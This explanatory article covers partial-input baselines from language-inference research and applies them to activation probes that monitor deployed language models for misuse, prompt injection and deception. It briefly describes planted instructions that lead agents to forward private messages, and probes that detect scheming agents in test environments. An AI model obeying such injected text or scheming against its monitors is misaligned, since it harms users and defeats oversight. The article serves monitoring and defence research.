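# Partial-input baselines for safety probes: what hypothesis-only results in language inference teach, and where the analogy fails

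## What a partial-input test is and what a safety probe is

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that researchers train and test with part of every example withheld, to find out how well it can predict the label without that part. The method comes from natural language processing, where researchers use it to check datasets. If a classifier can predict the labels from only part of each example, the dataset may not measure the skill it was meant to measure. A safety probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that detects a safety-relevant property, such as a harmful request or a lie, from a large language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text). Probes often score very well on their test sets, and withholding part of the input is one way to find out what those scores depend on.

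### Inference with half the evidence

Natural language inference is the task of labeling how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise, which is assumed to be true. The label is entailment if the premise establishes the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. For example, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a standard dataset for the task, pairs the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" with the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", which is a contradiction. With the same premise, "A boy is smiling" would be an entailment, and "The boy is waiting for his sister" would be neutral because it could be true or false.

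The hypothesis "the young boy is crying" can be a contradiction after one premise and an entailment after another, such as one about a sobbing boy. A classifier that gets only the hypothesis should therefore do little better than guessing, which is right one time in three when the three labels are equally common. In 2018 several groups ran this check, called the hypothesis-only baseline, and their classifiers did far better than guessing because the people who wrote the hypotheses tended to word them differently depending on the label. A pattern that predicts the label because of how people wrote or collected the data, and has nothing to do with the task, is called an annotation artifact.

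Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the general procedure in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to use.
2. Reduce every example to that part, in the training set and in the test set.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test that model on the reduced test set.

The third step, training a new model on the hypothesis alone, gives the model a fair chance to find any cues the hypothesis contains. It would be quicker to blank out the premise and test a classifier already trained on full pairs, but that classifier was not trained on input like this, so a poor result might reflect only the unfamiliar input. High accuracy from the new model shows that the dataset contains usable cues, but not that the full-input classifier relies on them.

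Reading through the examples can't replace a partial-input test because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an artifact is visible only in aggregate. A single item about a crying boy looks like a good test item. Noticing that crying boys appear mostly under one label takes thousands of items, and learning algorithms find regularities of that kind. The test also works on data other than sentence pairs. Researchers have trained models to answer questions about images without the image, and to pass reading comprehension tests with the paragraph but no question.

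A conversation with a language model divides most naturally into the user's request and the model's reply. A prompt-only test gives the classifier only the request, and a response-only test gives it only the reply. A metadata-only test withholds all the content and gives it only facts such as length, position in the conversation or the source of the data. Each test works on plain text with any ordinary classifier. Activations are harder to separate this way, because a token's activations also carry context from earlier in the conversation.

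### From text to alarm

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) divides the broad ways of monitoring a deployed model into two, according to what the monitor takes as input. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the deployed model's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor, or probe, takes the deployed model's internal activations and can score every token during the same pass in which the model processes it.

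A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own activation, a vector that in a large model holds several thousand numbers. The simplest probe in Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of Google DeepMind's work on its Gemini models, starts from one fixed layer near the middle of the stack. It takes the activation at each token and pools them, here by plain averaging, into a single vector. It then computes

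$$s = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{x} + b), \qquad \bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, $w$ is a list of weights with one entry for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If $w \cdot \bar{x} + b$ comes to 1.5, the score is 0.82; if it comes to −1.5, the score is 0.18. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

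This is logistic regression with activations in place of ordinary measurements. The developer collects texts labeled, say, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, runs the language model over them, stores the activations, and fits $w$ and $b$ so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself does not change. Only the labels indicate which property the probe should detect, so if the harmful examples also happen to be longer, weights that track length will lower the training error, as will weights that track harm. A cue that separates the classes but isn't the property the developer cares about is called a shortcut.

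Published probes differ at each step. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, chosen by comparing layers on held-out portions of the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joins the activations of all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector, and reports worse results whenever fewer layers were used. Some probes pool over the whole text, while others use a single position. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) uses only the last token before the model's reply begins.

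Pooling matters, and the best rule probably depends on the label. In a long document, a dangerous passage can be a tiny fraction of the tokens, so averaging can hide it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had this problem with prompts about biological weapons in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They scored each token separately, smoothed the scores with a moving average and kept the highest value. McKenzie and colleagues, who were detecting high-stakes conversations, found that plain averaging was nearly as good as a learned weighting of the tokens, while using the last token alone was consistently poor. Their explanation is that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it.

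The developer chooses the threshold after training. Kale and Vishwanath try both the default of 0.5 and a threshold that only 1% of normal traffic scores above. Setting the
 second requires no examples of attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose the value that minimised a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms on a validation set, with most weight on false alarms over ordinary, non-cyber prompts.

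### What developers use probes for

The Gemini probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to classify because a defender testing a network and an attacker breaking into one ask for much the same things. The probes of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and score both the request and the reply as the model generates it. McKenzie and colleagues target a broader category of interactions, those in which the model's output could have serious consequences, whether or not anybody means harm. This can include a request for medical advice.

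Deception is harder to label. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes trained on contextual falsehoods that the monitored model had not produced itself. The probes still detected scheming by AI agents in two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, and did better than every text monitor limited to the agents' actions, though according to the paper, false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments. Other probes detect injected instructions. An agent that reads email or web pages for its user will eventually read text planted by an attacker, such as an order to forward private messages, and it may obey. These probes inspect what the agent has just read before it takes its next step. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) lists prompt injection, unsafe intent and policy violations among the things developers now monitor with probes at run time.

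Probes are attractive because they take little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe over all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate monitor as small as Gemma 3 4B takes about 8 billion. So laboratories run the probe first and use it to select what a more compute-intensive classifier should examine. In December 2025 Anthropic ran such a system in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The combined system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

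Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same arrangement for cyber misuse, in which a probe screens all traffic and a trained language-model classifier examines whatever the probe escalates. Anthropic also runs injection probes in many of its products. In one test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time without the probes and 2.05% with them. Google has deployed probes for cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. In the experiments behind that deployment, Kramár and colleagues relied on the probe when its score was very high or very low and consulted a language model on the 8% of cases in between. This combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

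### Putting a number on a probe

Suppose a probe scores eight conversations. The three harmful ones get 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and the five harmless ones get 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe raises three alarms. Two are for harmful conversations, so it catches two of the three, a true-positive rate of 67%. The other is for one of the five harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 20%. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is two thirds.

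All of these change when the threshold moves. The usual summary that does not depend on a threshold is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Here there are 15 such pairs, and the probe orders all but one correctly, scoring a harmless example at 0.60 and a harmful one at 0.40. AUROC is therefore 14/15, or 0.93. Random scores would give 0.5.

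AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when a probe keeps harmless cases out of the top of its ranking. A common way to compute it is to go down the list from the highest score and average the precision at each harmful case. In the example, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which average 0.92. Random scores would give roughly the share of harmful cases in the data, here 0.375, so readers need to know that share to interpret an AUPRC.

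AUROC and AUPRC diverge when harm is rare. If each harmless conversation is replaced with a hundred copies of itself, AUROC stays at 0.93 and the false-positive rate at 20%, but only two of the 102 alarms are now correct, and AUPRC drops to 0.68. Harmful conversations are often an even smaller share of real traffic. Kale and Vishwanath calculated the resulting workload for injection probes on a simulated stream in which 1% of the texts an agent read contained an attack. At the default threshold of 0.5, a probe trained in the usual way sent a median of 315,000 texts in every million to the second check, which would take about 88 hours at one second each.

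A probe with a high AUROC can thus still be a mediocre detector at the false-positive rates a developer could tolerate. The preferred probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On the test datasets, at a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measure the area under the ROC curve only over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

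A stricter threshold or a better metric doesn't show what a probe's scores depend on. AUROC measures how well a probe separates the two classes in a test set, regardless of what information it uses to do so. Kale and Vishwanath found that probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 on the standard test for injection probes. A logistic regression reached 0.91 to 0.98 using seven numbers that describe position in the conversation and length of text, with no access to activations or words. If a probe scores 0.99, how much of that score could a classifier get from only part of the conversation?

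## Hypothesis-only classifiers and the writing habits they exposed

In 2018, three groups working independently trained classifiers on the hypotheses in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, with the premises removed. The classifiers labeled between 63% and 69% of the test items correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34%. Most of the cues the classifiers relied on came from what the dataset's instructions asked people to write. Language models given the same instructions have since produced hypotheses that are even easier to classify without a premise.

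### Three experiments

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and adjacent word pairs. It scored 67.0% on SNLI hypotheses alone. In the same test on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from many genres, such as fiction, letters and telephone speech, it scored 53.9% on genres in its training data and 52.3% on other genres. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35% on MultiNLI. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

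Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, got nearly as far with a simpler tool, Naive Bayes. It picks the label $y$ that maximises

$$P(y)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of training hypotheses with that label and $P(x_i \mid y)$ is how often the hypothesis's $i$-th word turns up under it. Word order plays no part. This scored 63.3% on SNLI. On another dataset, SICK, it scored 56.7%, the same as the most common label, because it answered "neutral" for all but 8 of the 4,927 test items. Both datasets start from captions in the same photo collection, but people composed the SNLI hypotheses, while hand-written rules produced the sentences in SICK. Tsuchiya suspected that this difference explained the results.

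Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) conducted the broadest survey, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They adapted a neural inference model to take only the hypothesis and ran it on ten datasets, which they grouped by origin. In elicited datasets, people wrote a hypothesis to fit a given premise and label. In judged datasets, people labeled existing pairs. In recast datasets, programs converted material from other language tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, on development data for MultiNLI and test data for the rest.

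| Dataset | Origin | Labeled pairs | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Elicited | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 | 35 |
| SPR | Recast | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 | 21 |
| MultiNLI | Elicited | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 | 20 |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 7 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 5 |
| FN+ | Recast | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 | 4 |
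| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
| DPR | Recast | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On SPR it even beat 80.6%, the best published result for models that had both sentences. The largest relative gains were on the two elicited datasets, but Poliak and colleagues saw no consistent trend by dataset origin.

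The four datasets without a gain are harder to interpret than the others because they are also the smallest, so the classifier may have had too few examples to learn from. The same doubt applies to Tsuchiya's comparison, since SICK had 4,500 training pairs and SNLI about 550,000. Gururangan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which negation was highly predictive of the labels in SICK.

### One premise, three labels, three sentences

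Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. Each worker got a photo caption as the premise and wrote three sentences about the photo, one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the entailed sentence was "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral one was "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", and the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

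All three follow habits that recur across the dataset. The safest way to write something true is to make the caption vaguer, so a dog becomes an animal, a guitar becomes an instrument and an exact number becomes "at least" or "some". For neutral sentences, workers added a detail that the caption left open, often a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". To contradict the caption, they negated it or chose an activity that ruled it out. Poliak and colleagues found that "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps" were among the ten words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI. The photos mostly show people doing things, so saying that the person is asleep contradicts nearly all of them.

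The instructions probably encouraged this. Their example premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers, since "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most associated with entailment. Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments.

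The same procedure gives a premise-only classifier nothing to learn, because each premise comes with one hypothesis per label and so appears equally often under all three labels. The hypothesis can still reveal the label, since the worker knew the label before writing the hypothesis, and having equal numbers of each label doesn't prevent this. A safety dataset would have the same problem if someone wrote one harmful and one harmless reply to every prompt. A classifier would learn nothing from the prompts alone, but it could pick up the writer's habits from the replies.

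Some of the cues that Poliak and colleagues found came from sources other than writing habits. In FN+, a program made many of the non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in a wrong word, which often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 50 hypotheses that their classifier had correctly labeled as entailed and 50 it had correctly labeled as not entailed. They found that 88% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 20% of the second.

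SPR hypotheses attribute properties to the participants in an event, and ordinary knowledge is enough to judge many of them. For example, we don't need the premise to know that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues put this in a separate category, because it isn't a flaw for a model to use real-world regularities. Harm labels raise the same issue, since a request or a reply can be plainly harmful on its own.

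### How strongly a word goes with a label

Gururangan and colleagues identified the telling words with pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together with how often they would coincide if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose a dataset has 300 hypotheses, 100 for each label. The middle columns of this invented table show how many hypotheses contain each word, and the last two give the word's PMI with contradiction, using natural logarithms.

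| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI | PMI after adding 10 to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| sleeping | 3 | 3 | 24 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| man | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| hammock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.06 |

For "nobody", $p(w,c)$ is 11/300, $p(w)$ is 12/300 and $p(c)$ is 1/3. The word and the label therefore occur together 2.75 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm of that ratio, the PMI, is 1.01. "Man" is equally common under every label, so its PMI is zero. The ratio is also the share of the word's occurrences that fall under the label, divided by the label's overall share. With three equally common labels, the ratio can't exceed 3, so the highest possible PMI is 1.10.

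"Hammock" reaches that maximum on a single occurrence, which is very weak evidence. Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to every count before calculating. In this small table, adding 10 has the same effect. "Hammock" falls almost to zero, and "sleeping" overtakes "nobody" because "sleeping" is more common. Poliak and colleagues used the share of a word's occurrences that fell under each label, left out words with fewer than five occurrences, and ranked the rest by frequency.

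The real associations range from mild to almost perfect. In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, Nguyen (2023) examined the most common subjects and verbs in SNLI hypotheses. When the main verb was "sitting", 54% of the hypotheses were contradictions and only 16% were neutral. Phrases can predict the label better than single words. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) found that 96.4% of SNLI hypotheses containing "A human" were entailments, while 99.7% of those containing "tall human" were neutral. A classifier given only such patterns scored 64.4%, not far below fastText.

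Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the words that best predict a label are not very frequent. Deleting a short list of suspicious words would therefore leave many others. The cues also remain in the dataset. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the top contradiction words for a hypothesis-only model on SNLI were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

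If the writing task creates the cues, changing the task should weaken them. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, tested this by collecting five sets of 8,500 examples from one pool of professional annotators. For the baseline set, annotators wrote into empty boxes, as in MultiNLI. They got regular feedback that discouraged systematic patterns, but this set still had word-label associations like MultiNLI's. All four alternative procedures weakened the associations at least slightly. The most effective one filled each box with a copy of the premise for the annotator to edit. This largely removed the association between negation and contradiction without creating a strong new association.

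This is better evidence about the cause than a comparison of existing datasets, which differ in size and subject as well as in how people made them. But when Bowman and colleagues used each set to prepare models for other language tasks, none of the four alternatives, including the cleaner ones, improved on the baseline.

### Easy and hard test items

A hypothesis-only classifier can also divide a test set into easy and hard items. Gururangan and colleagues called an item easy if fastText labeled it correctly without the premise, and hard if it did not. They then trained three of the strongest inference models of the time on complete pairs and scored them on each subset. On SNLI, the best model scored 86.5% on the whole test set, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones.

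Tsuchiya made the same kind of split with Naive Bayes, which gave 6,219 easy items and 3,605 hard ones. A full-input model scored 87.8% on the easy items and 57.8% on the hard ones. Tsuchiya then replaced every word of the premises with a symbol for an unknown word and ran the same trained model again. It scored 66.0% on the easy items and 33.7% on the hard ones. The high score on the easy items indicates that the model could label many of them without using the premise. The low score on the hard items proves little, because the altered input was unfamiliar to the model.

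The hard subset is not a clean test set, and training only on hard examples would not produce a model free of bias from these cues. Gururangan and colleagues give the example that if every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and become a cue for those labels. They also point out that easy items can contain real inference, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". The problem lies in how the examples are distributed, not in any individual example, so the researchers suggest balancing the cues across labels instead of eliminating them.

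Later models narrowed the gap between the subsets. Liu and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, on the hard items from 2018. It scored 82.7%, ten points above the best of the three models Gururangan and colleagues had tested. Liu and colleagues also built a stricter split, in which an item counted as hard only if every telltale phrase in its hypothesis pointed to a wrong label, and as easy only if every one pointed to the right label. On that split, RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the easy items and 75.8% on the hard ones.

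### Images, passages and stories

Partial-input tests had already exposed a similar problem in visual question answering, where a model gets a photo and a question about it. In the VQA dataset, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%. The question writers were looking at the photo, and few people ask about a clock tower unless they can see one. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) trained a model on the questions alone. It scored 48.2%, compared with 27.4% for always answering "yes" and between 54% and 60% for three models that also had the photo.

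They repaired the dataset by adding a second photo for most questions. A worker looked through 24 photos similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A classifier without the photos must then get one of the two wrong. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had introduced the same kind of pairing for yes-or-no questions about clip-art scenes. A question-only model trained on the balanced data still scored 43.0%. One reason is that workers found no suitable second photo for 22% of the questions. Few photos, for example, show a banana that isn't yellow. The strongest of the three models, trained on the old data, fell from 60.4% to 54.2% on the balanced test. Training it on the balanced data, which is about twice as large, raised its score to 59.1%.

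In reading comprehension, a model answers a question about a passage, and either part can be withheld. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, kept each model's design and corrupted one of the inputs, for example by assigning questions to passages at random. The results varied widely by dataset. On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks, passage-only models scored above 50% on 14. The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences of a story and asks for a word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a verb, one model scored 55.7% with only the incomplete sentence and 52.5% when it also had the story. SQuAD, in which the answer is a span of the passage, was much harder to answer from one input. A model that scored 79.1 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer fell to 14.8 without the question and 4.0 without the passage.

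Kaushik and Lipton recommend that every new dataset include such baselines, and that anyone who claims an improved model report them too. Without them, a gain that authors attribute to better matching of question and passage might come from better use of the passage alone. Kaushik and Lipton worry that researchers have little incentive to report these baselines, because an unflattering one can make a paper harder to publish.

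Story endings give the clearest evidence that a writing task itself leaves traces in the text. In the story cloze task, a model gets the first four sentences of a story and chooses between a right and a wrong ending. The same person wrote both endings, so differences between writers could not reveal the answer. The dataset's creators had tried nine baselines, and all scored close to chance, which is 50%. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017), Schwartz, Sap and colleagues trained a linear classifier that chose the right ending 72.4% of the time without the story, using only sentence length and short sequences of words and characters. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, had fewer pronouns and used more negative words such as "hates".

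Schwartz and colleagues also compared coherent endings by people who had written the whole story with coherent endings by people who had read someone else's first four sentences and added a fifth. Their classifier told the two kinds apart 68.5% of the time, even though both fit their stories equally well for the purposes of the task and differed only in how people came to write them. A safety dataset can have the same flaw if its harmful and harmless examples come from different writing tasks, even when every label is correct.

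### When language models write the sentences

Language models now do much of the writing that crowdworkers once did. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether this removes the crowdworkers' habits by giving SNLI's original instructions to several models. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, which made about 134,000 pairs. The researchers checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each dataset, Naive Bayes and BERT (a small pretrained language model). The figures in the table are percentages.

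| Who wrote the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with | Naive Bayes accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (SNLI) | 92.7 | 64 | 72 |
| Mistral 7b | 83.7 | 80 | 86 |
| Llama-2 70b | 89.7 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 92 | 96 |

GPT-4 produced the most accurate labels and the most predictable sentences. Someone who spot-checked its work would have judged it slightly better than the crowdworkers', but it was repetitive, with "swimming in a pool" appearing in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions.

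The models' writing habits also resembled people's. All three used general words such as "outdoors" for entailment, and added purposes and feelings for neutral sentences. BERT trained on the crowdworkers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's but only 72% on the crowdworkers' own. GPT-4 seems to have used some of the same strategies more consistently than the people did. The models also copied from the worked example about the dogs. "Sitting" and "couch", which appeared in the example's contradiction, became strong contradiction cues in Mistral's data.

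In a fuller account, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak gave a Naive Bayes classifier only the ten most informative words as features. It scored above 60% on each machine-written dataset but barely beat always guessing the most common label on SNLI. They used a single prompt, and the models handled each premise separately, so a model could not follow the advice given to crowdworkers not to reuse the same sentence. Varying the prompt or filtering out repeated phrases might reduce these biases. But a developer who asks a language model for a harmful and a harmless version of each conversation, and keeps all the output, is repeating this experiment with different labels.

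Dataset builders now run partial-input tests more routinely, but not always in a form that could detect many artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two general-purpose Gemma models and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, and a model that always answered "neutral" because it had no premise would also score below a third. A low score is weak evidence of robustness unless the model was first trained on the dataset's hypotheses.

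The test has also spread to newer tasks. *DSGym* (2026) withholds the data files from agents that do data analysis and finds that they can still complete some tasks, such as deciding whether a variable named "smoke" is numerical or categorical. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long online discussions, checks whether models can answer from the options or the question's wording.

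*BenchMarker* (2026) gives language models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions, and distinguishes two ways they can still choose correctly. Suppose the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might infer that the missing question was probably about recycling, and answer that question. To tell these apart, *BenchMarker* has the model guess the question and uses a second model to check the guess. A classifier that gets only a chatbot's reply could also succeed in the second way, since a reply often reveals what the user asked.

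## What high and low partial-input scores prove

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from hypothesis-only scores such as the 67% on SNLI:

1. A classifier can get much of the dataset right from the hypothesis alone.
2. A model trained on both sentences gets it right in the same way.
3. That model will do badly on other data.

A high score shows only that a classifier can do well with the hypothesis alone. As Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, the hypothesis-only classifier is a different model from the one trained on both sentences, and the two may not rely on the same cues. The score also doesn't show how the model trained on both sentences will do on other data, which may also contain the cue. A low score shows even less, because a dataset can contain an obvious cue that no partial-input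 classifier could use.

### Cues that need both parts

Feng and colleagues built two versions of SNLI to show this. In the first, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis appears equally often under all three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't beat chance. A classifier given both sentences can get the label from the premise alone.

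A premise-only test would catch this immediately, so the second version hides the label from that test as well. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The combination gives the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
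| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. A classifier that sees A in the premise but not the hypothesis still has three equally likely labels to choose from. If these nine combinations make up the whole dataset, a premise-only classifier and a hypothesis-only classifier each score one in three, while a classifier with both code words gets everything right. In the notation of information theory,

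$$I(Y;P) = I(Y;H) = 0, \qquad I(Y;P,H) = \log 3$$

where $Y$ is the label, $P$ and $H$ are the two code words, and $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Neither code word says anything about the label, and together they settle it.

A safety dataset could have the same flaw by accident. Suppose a developer has two collections of prompts and two models to write the responses. The harmful examples combine the first collection with the first model, or the second collection with the second model, and the harmless examples use the other two combinations. A prompt-only test and a response-only test could both score at chance, yet a probe could separate the classes perfectly by recognizing which collection the prompt came from and which model wrote the response.

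SNLI itself contains milder cues of this kind. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier that scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. When they gave the hypothesis-only version the last noun of the premise as well, its accuracy rose to 74.6%. The hypothesis-only classifier had got 29.9% of the items wrong, and these counted as hard, so the 4.5-point gain amounts to 15% of the hard items.

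One of those items was the crying boy example, whose premise ends in the word "camera". The classifier wrongly answered "entailment" from the hypothesis alone. With "camera" added, it answered "contradiction", and the most similar training examples were now contradictions that paired a crying child with a caption about a camera.

Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because a single noun looks useless to a person. That seems a little too strict, since people tend to smile at cameras, so the word "camera" is slight evidence against crying. But relying on a single noun is still far from making the inference the dataset was meant to test, and items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong may be solvable with a cue not much more sophisticated than the ones it uses.

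### A score is a lower bound

A low score can also mean that the classifier was too weak, even when the cue lies entirely in the part it received. With two equally common labels, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach from a part $x$ of the input is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_0)$$

where $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the distributions of $x$ under the two labels. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Nobody can compute this distance for real text. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, note that any single classifier gives only a lower bound on it.

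Their own results show how loose the bound can be. MMLU-Pro is an exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, so guessing scores 10%. Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, scored 23% when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with the options and no question, and 41% after they trained it on options alone.

Prompting a model without training it is now the more common test for benchmarks with images, and it can miss large differences between datasets. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided each benchmark into five parts, trained a text-only model on four of them and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until every question had been scored. Before training, the model scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos. Both scores are close to chance. Training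 added 5 points on MMStar and 14 on VSI-Bench, whose questions a program generated from templates. In CV-Bench, also built from templates, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned them.

GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems, without seeing the images. Yet training the smaller text-only model on MMMU's other questions did not raise its score. Brown and colleagues conclude that success without the images comes mostly from what models already know, not from patterns in the test. A developer who finds that a language model can label replies without the prompts could compare its scores before and after training on the dataset to see how much of the score comes from patterns in the dataset.

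### Filtering until the baseline fails

If a partial-input classifier can find the predictable examples, a dataset builder can use it to get rid of them. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, did this for a test of common sense in which a model reads a video caption and picks the likeliest next event from four endings. The right ending comes from the video's real next caption, and a language model wrote most of the wrong ones. The researchers generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption and chose among them with a procedure they called adversarial filtering:

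1. Split the data at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test part, replace wrong endings that the classifier catches with ones it finds more convincing.
4. Repeat with a new split until the classifier stops getting worse.

The classifier combined four simple models of style that used features such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. On the finished dataset, fastText scored at most 29% from the endings alone, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model with the full input scored 59%, and people scored 88%. But a stronger ending-only model already scored about 43%, and Zellers and colleagues wrote that subtle artifacts probably remained.

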